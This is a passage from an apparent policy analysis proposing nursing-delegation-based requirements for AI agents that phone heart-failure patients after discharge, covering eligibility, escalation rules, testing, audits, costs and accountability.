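The American Nurses Association (ANA) convened a think tank in April 2026 and released its findings in May. The findings list five risks, including overreliance on AI and unclear accountability when a tool influences care (American Nurses Association, 2026). The five near-term actions are mostly tasks for the profession, such as writing guardrails and compiling a "nursing AI playbook".

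*ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) describes the think tank's principles that nurses should have final authority over all care decisions and must understand how a tool generates its output. The findings also include an "accountability vacuum" between the nurse, the institution and the developer. Final authority helps clarify who is accountable at the bedside, where a nurse can reject a suggestion. On a call that no nurse hears, the same principle could mean that the agent must not end the call by itself. It could also mean that the nurse is accountable for a decision she had no part in, which would make the problem worse.

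The American Academy of Nursing's February 2026 position statement, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, is more specific. It calls for disclosure whenever a provider uses AI in triage. It also calls for hospitals to study how a system will change nurses' work before they deploy it, because automation can "shift invisible labor to nurses". For example, nurses might spend an hour a day phoning back patients whom an agent couldn't understand. The Academy wants every organisation's policy to require a human in the loop, but doesn't specify what that human must do. A nurse who reads every patient's answers would meet this requirement, but arguably so would one who only waits for transfers.

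Canadian regulators mostly address nurses who use an AI tool themselves. The most detailed advice is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the College of Registered Nurses of Alberta. It says that a chatbot must not present itself as human and that a nurse must obtain informed consent before each use of an AI tool. The college considers organisations legally responsible for what their chatbots tell people. It also wants nurses to verify any pre-screening questionnaire that an AI has conducted, a case close to the heart-failure call, but it doesn't explain how. Phoning the patient again would defeat the purpose of using the AI, and a nurse who only read the transcript wouldn't notice a word the AI had misheard.

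Ontario's regulator, the College of Nurses of Ontario (CNO), offers mainly questions for reflection. One is whether a nurse can use AI if her employer has no policy on it, which CNO's page leaves unanswered. CNO's rule on records is firmer. According to its *Can Nurses Use Artificial Intelligence Tools to Document Client Care?*, nurses have been accountable since February 2026 for anything AI writes in a patient's record and must check that it is accurate and complete.

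The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, focuses on the employer. In September 2025 it published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance says hospitals should designate someone to lead the use of AI, ask vendors how they tested a tool, monitor it locally and recheck it after updates. They should check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. However, the guidance counts "patient communication" among care support services, so a hospital could classify a follow-up call as care support and check it lightly. The guidance also says hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate".

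A voluntary certification followed in June 2026. According to *24x7*, it covers a hospital's governance, not individual AI products. Commission officials told *Healthcare Dive* that they had considered specifying who should sit on a governance committee but decided against it because one person may fill several roles in a small hospital, such as a chief operating officer who also repairs the boiler.

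These bodies broadly agree that humans should stay responsible, that staff need training and that patients should usually know about the AI. The Academy, the Alberta college and the Joint Commission all leave out the numbers a hospital would need, such as how many calls to check, how many missed warning signs are too many, or how quickly a nurse must respond.

### From delegation duties to requirements for agents

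Nursing has concrete rules for delegating to aides. The duties in ANA and NCSBN's *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019) don't bind a hospital that uses an AI agent, because software is not a delegatee. But most of the dangers those duties address remain when software makes the decision.

In the table, "law" means a rule that is binding in at least one state, "guidance" means advice from a professional or accrediting body, and "proposal" means a measure that goes beyond both.

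| Requirement for the agent | Duty it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Written list of permitted and excluded tasks | The employer writes down what nurses may and may not delegate | Law reserves assessment for nurses; the list is a proposal |
| Only stable or predictable patients | The patient's condition must be stable | Proposal |
| Competence tests for each use and version | The employer checks competence for each task and repeats the check | Guidance; the pass mark is a proposal |
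| Written escalation rules | The nurse tells the aide what to report and how soon | Proposal |
| A reachable nurse who can stop the agent | The nurse stays available and can take the task back | Proposal |
| Audits sized to the harm sought | The nurse monitors the task and evaluates the outcome | Guidance; the size is a proposal |
| A named accountable officer | The employer names a nurse leader to oversee delegation | Guidance; answering for unheard calls is a proposal |
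| A nurse's right to refuse | Delegation is at the nurse's discretion | Law for aides in some states; a proposal for agents |
| Disclosure to patients | Nurses wear identification | Law in some states; guidance elsewhere |
| Incident reports and a route to withdrawal | The nurse reports problems, and the nurse leader decides whether the aide continues | Guidance for reports; withdrawal rules are a proposal |

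Under the guidelines, an aide may not make "any decisions or modifications" without first consulting the nurse. An AI agent may need to rephrase a question for someone who is hard of hearing, so its task list should permit rephrasing. The list should exclude advising on doses and deciding that a symptom can wait. It should also exclude telling a patient that she is doing well, because that is the conclusion of an assessment.

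**Eligibility.** The guidelines let a nurse consider the needs of a "patient or population", so a nurse leader could define the group that the agent calls. But stability varies between patients and can change from day to day, so an RN should confirm each patient before adding them to the list. Automatic enrolment skips this step.

Software needs a new competence check for each new version as well as each new task. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI want vendors to tell hospitals about updates that might require a check. The hospital's contract with the vendor should go further and let the hospital keep using the old version until the new one passes.

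**Escalation.** The agent needs written instructions on what to report and how soon, including an instruction to call a nurse about any doubtful answer. Some needless callbacks are acceptable, as is some overtriage by nurses.

An aide must give up a task when the nurse asks for it back. The equivalent for an AI phone agent is a control that lets the nurse on duty remove one patient or halt every call without asking a manager or the vendor. The Alberta college recommends that employers have "safety stop protocols" once robots can work autonomously, as phone agents already do.

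Auditing a small random sample of calls is enough to find a common fault, such as mishearing numbers. To find rare harm, the hospital should start with the patients who were harmed and review their earlier calls.

One officer should be accountable for every call that no nurse heard. The Joint Commission recommends a designated person with technical expertise, while the delegation guidelines recommend a nurse leader. If these are different people, each may assume the other is monitoring those calls. A chief nursing officer would often be suitable if she has the authority to suspend the contract. At a site with only one licensed nurse, the guidelines make that nurse responsible for delegation, but it would be unfair to give her an agent she cannot switch off.

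If a nurse refuses to delegate calls to an AI agent, the employer must provide staff to phone any patient she takes off the agent's list, because she can't make hundreds of calls herself.

A nurse who reports faulty software also needs protection from retaliation. NCSBN's Model Act forbids retaliation against people who make good-faith reports, but the relevant section concerns reports about nurses and applicants, so it does not clearly cover her. The 2026 text also lacks a clause from an earlier version that let people punished for reporting sue for at least $5,000 and get their jobs back.

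**Disclosure.** The Model Act requires nurses to wear identification when they give direct care, so that patients know who is treating them. An agent that phones patients can't wear a badge, so it should say that it is automated and offer to connect them to a human. California already requires something similar for automated clinical messages. The Academy also wants patients to be told about training data and known biases, which is too much for a phone call but could go in a discharge leaflet.

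**Incidents and withdrawal.** The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend reporting incidents confidentially to an independent body, with names removed, so that other hospitals can learn from them. But this reporting is voluntary, and it doesn't stop the agent from making more calls. The hospital should write down in advance when it will switch the agent off, because it will be under pressure to keep the calls going once its staffing depends on them.

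### The heart-failure call under these requirements

A health system that discharges 2,000 heart failure patients a year and wants to phone each of them five times in the first month would need to make 10,000 calls a year.

Before discharge, an RN decides whether the agent may call the patient. The patient must have been on the same diuretic tablets for at least a day, so that staff have had some chance to see whether the tablets control the fluid. The patient must also own a scale, be able to hold a phone conversation, and speak a language in which the agent has passed its tests. Patients with dementia or an implanted heart pump do not qualify. If 1,600 of 2,000 patients qualify, nurses phone the other 400.

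The agent may ask about weight, breathing, sleep, swelling, dizziness and medicines, and it may repeat the clinic's phone number, but it may not interpret the answers. At the end of the call, it tells the patient that a nurse will read her answers that day. The nurse sees the patient's own words and numbers and can open the recording with one click, because an AI summary might omit a detail such as the patient sleeping in an armchair.

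Some answers cannot wait for that reading. A clinician approves the following rules. Ordinary program code applies the numerical ones, so the language model has no discretion over them.

| What happens on the call | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, fainting, new confusion or breathlessness at rest | The agent tells her to call 911 and alerts the nurse, who checks within minutes that she did | Minutes matter, and patients don't always act on advice |
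| Weight three pounds or more above the first weight at home, or above the last call | A nurse phones within an hour | Fluid may be building up |
| Sleeping upright, extra pillows, new swelling or more breathlessness than at discharge | A nurse phones within an hour | Patients can worsen without gaining weight |
| Weight down five pounds or more, or dizziness on standing | A nurse phones within an hour | The diuretic may be removing too much fluid |
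| A missed dose, or a medicine that isn't on the discharge list | A nurse or pharmacist phones the same day | The patient may be taking the wrong drug |
| No weight, a vague answer after one repeat, an early hang-up or no reply | A nurse phones the same day | A missing answer is not a normal answer |
| The patient asks for a person | The agent transfers her immediately | She may have a reason that she won't tell a machine |

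The three-pound threshold is cautious. The American Heart Association advises patients to report a gain of two to three pounds in a day or five in a week. In a 2007 study by Sarwat Chaudhry and colleagues, patients who gained between two and five pounds in a week had nearly three times the odds of a heart-failure admission. Comparing each weight with the first one taken at home also catches a slow gain that never reaches three pounds between calls. The baseline has to come from the patient's own scale because a hospital scale might differ from it by more than three pounds.

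Every three months, the officer reviews each rule's results. At the 20-to-1 ratio used earlier for triage, a rule is worth keeping if it identifies at least one patient who needed treatment for every 20 needless callbacks. That ratio is a judgment, and arguably too strict here, because a needless phone call is a much smaller burden than a needless trip to hospital.

A patient who triggers an urgent rule comes off the agent's list until a nurse has reassessed them. The agent phones patients only while a named nurse is on duty and has time for callbacks, and it spreads its about 22 daily calls over several hours. It stops dialling if two patients are waiting for the nurse to call them back.

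Nurses or trained actors make 300 test calls before launch and before any new model or speech-recognition system goes live. In each call, warning signs come out only if the agent asks. The agent fails if it misses even one, which would raise the upper limit on its miss rate from about 1% to 1.6%. The vendor would then have to fix the fault and pass with new cases, because the agent might have memorised the old ones. For a small change of wording, replaying recorded answers may be enough.

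Once the agent is live, a nurse listens to 60 random calls a month. Sixty calls without an error indicate an error rate below about 5%, and 720 over a year indicate a rate below about 0.4%. A nurse also phones one in 20 of the patients whose answers triggered nothing, to check whether they omitted anything. If a patient dies or returns to hospital within the month, someone listens to that patient's last call.

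The agent stops all calls the same day if it fails to raise an alert about an emergency symptom or if nobody responds to an alert. One failure is enough because every call uses the same software. Nurses would then have to phone that day's 22 patients, which would take nearly four hours at ten minutes each. The health system must keep that capacity available, or it won't be willing to stop the agent.

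### Three errors

In the first case, a patient whose first weight at home was 180 pounds says she now weighs 184. She sounds cheerful, and the agent moves on to her medicines. The escalation rule catches this error because the code subtracts the first weight from the new one and alerts a nurse regardless of the patient's tone.

If the agent hears "180" instead, the rule will not trigger. The agent should read the number back, though a tired patient may agree without listening. The nurse who reads the answers later will see an ordinary 180. Only the test calls and the random audit would show how often this happens, and neither is likely to help this patient.

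The second error is mishearing a drug's name. Suppose the patient takes hydralazine, which some people with heart failure take, and the agent hears "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine. Hydroxyzine isn't on her discharge list, so a pharmacist phones her and clears up the confusion. The task list also doesn't allow the agent to give advice on medicines, so it cannot tell her to stop taking the drug.

The opposite mistake, in which the agent mishears the wrong drug as the right one, is more dangerous. For example, a patient might pick up an old bottle of hydroxyzine and read the name correctly, but the agent hears "hydralazine" because that drug is on her list. The name it heard matches the list, so no rule is triggered. The competence test is the requirement most likely to catch this, but only if some test callers name the wrong drug in each pair. An agent that fails the test could ask patients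 to spell the name on the label.

In the third case, the patient answers every question with "I'm fine, dear". The escalation rule requires a number for her weight and a specific answer about where she slept. She has given neither, so a nurse phones her that day. She may tell the nurse about the armchair or repeat that she is fine.

She could also report a normal weight and deny every symptom because she doesn't want to go back to hospital. The recording would then contain no mistake for an auditor to find. The nurse's calls to one in 20 of the apparently well patients would catch some people like her but miss most. A human nurse on the phone could also miss the problem, though a visit or a blood test might reveal it.

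### Objections

#### The cost

The plan needs a lot of nursing time. The table gives an estimate, assuming that a nurse's call takes ten minutes, reading one patient's answers takes one minute, a quarter of the agent's calls need a callback, and a fifth of patients return to hospital within the month.

| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Phoning the 400 patients whom the agent may not call | 333 |
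| Calling back after 2,000 of the agent's calls | 333 |
| Reading the answers from the other 6,000 | 100 |
| Phoning one in 20 of those patients anyway | 50 |
| Listening to 60 random calls a month | 72 |
| Reviewing the last call before each readmission | 32 |
| Making 300 test calls for each of four versions | 120 |
| Total | 1,040 |

Nurses could make all 10,000 calls in about 1,670 hours, so the agent saves about 630 hours, or 38%. At $60 an hour, the saving is about $38,000 before the health system pays the vendor, its own IT staff or the officer. The saving may be smaller still because Medicare may require a person to make the two-day contact.

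So the objection is correct for a health system this size, which would probably do better to hire another nurse. A system ten times as large would save nearly half the hours, about 8,000 a year, because the test calls and the random audit needn't grow with the number of patients. Smaller hospitals that use the same version of the agent could share the tests, but each would still have to test the agent on its own patients' accents and check that somebody answers the agent's alerts.

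Most of the remaining cost comes from people phoning patients who may be ill. An agent that is cheaper because it skips those callbacks provides less care.

#### Patients who would otherwise get no call

The best argument against the plan is that many hospitals phone few patients after discharge, and strict rules might leave the others without any follow-up call. However, a bad call can be worse for a patient than no call.

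Suppose that 100 patients are getting worse at home and 40 of them would ring the clinic on their own. If an agent calls all 100 and detects that 75 are getting worse, 75 patients get help instead of 40, even if the call falsely reassures the other 25 and none of them rings. But an agent that detects only 30 could leave the group worse off, because false reassurance might stop some of the 40 from ringing. If none of the patients it misses ring, the agent has to detect more patients than would have rung on their own. A hospital can't assume that an agent does this without testing it.

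Some requirements can be relaxed if nobody would otherwise phone the patients. A clinic might read routine answers on the next working day and drop the extra calls to patients who seem well, as long as the agent tells patients when someone will read their answers. The tests, the emergency rule and the disclosure should stay. If the clinic has no one to read the answers, the agent should only give reminders, because a patient who has described her symptoms will reasonably expect someone to act on them.

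A hospital that wants these looser terms should have to show how many patients it phoned the year before. Otherwise it could lay off the nurses who make the calls and then claim to qualify because no one is making them.

#### Rules written for people

Under the guidelines, an aide should accept only tasks she is comfortable doing, partly because she can feel when a task is beyond her ability and say so. Software has no real equivalent of this. Rules for aides are also based on the assumptions that a person who did a task well last week can still do it this week, and that one aide's mistake is little evidence of how her colleagues will perform.

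This objection is partly right, and where it is, the plan departs from the rules for aides. It replaces the aide's sense of her own limits with a written eligibility list, repeats the tests when the software changes, and stops all calls after one serious miss. It also requires far more test calls than any employer would ask of an aide.

The ban on assessment may eventually prove too strict, because an agent could show that it assesses patients safely without a nurse's education and licence. The Alberta college leaves room for this, as it wants AI to support direct contact with patients rather than replace it until some uses have "proven to be safely managed". The proof should come from a trial in which nurses and the agent phone similar patients and independent reviewers count the deteriorations each misses. If the agent missed no more than the nurses did, a legislature or board would have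 good reason to widen the task list. A hospital shouldn't widen it alone, because the law reserves assessment for nurses regardless of the hospital's own results.

#### Who gets the blame

A nurse who reads every patient's answers is easy to blame when a patient has a bad outcome. The plan limits her duty to what reaches her, which on an average day is about 16 routine sets of answers and five or six callbacks. The system records what her screen displayed. She is responsible if she overlooks "slept in the chair" in a patient's own words. The officer is responsible for any warning the agent never passed on, and for giving her more answers than she had time to read.

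A court or a board of nursing might not accept that division, because a hospital's policy doesn't bind either of them. The officer might also be a nurse whose own licence is at risk. Under the guidelines, the delegating nurse has overall accountability for the patient, and a lawyer could quote this against her even though software is not a delegatee. The plan also exposes the nurse to some blame that she would escape if the agent worked alone, because it asks her to read the answers. That exposure is worth accepting for the patients' sake, but only if she has time to read the answers properly and can halt the calls when she doesn't.

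A legislature could settle the matter by making employers responsible for automated calls that no licensed person reviewed. A board of nursing could help sooner by publishing a position statement that it will judge nurses on the answers and alerts that reached them.
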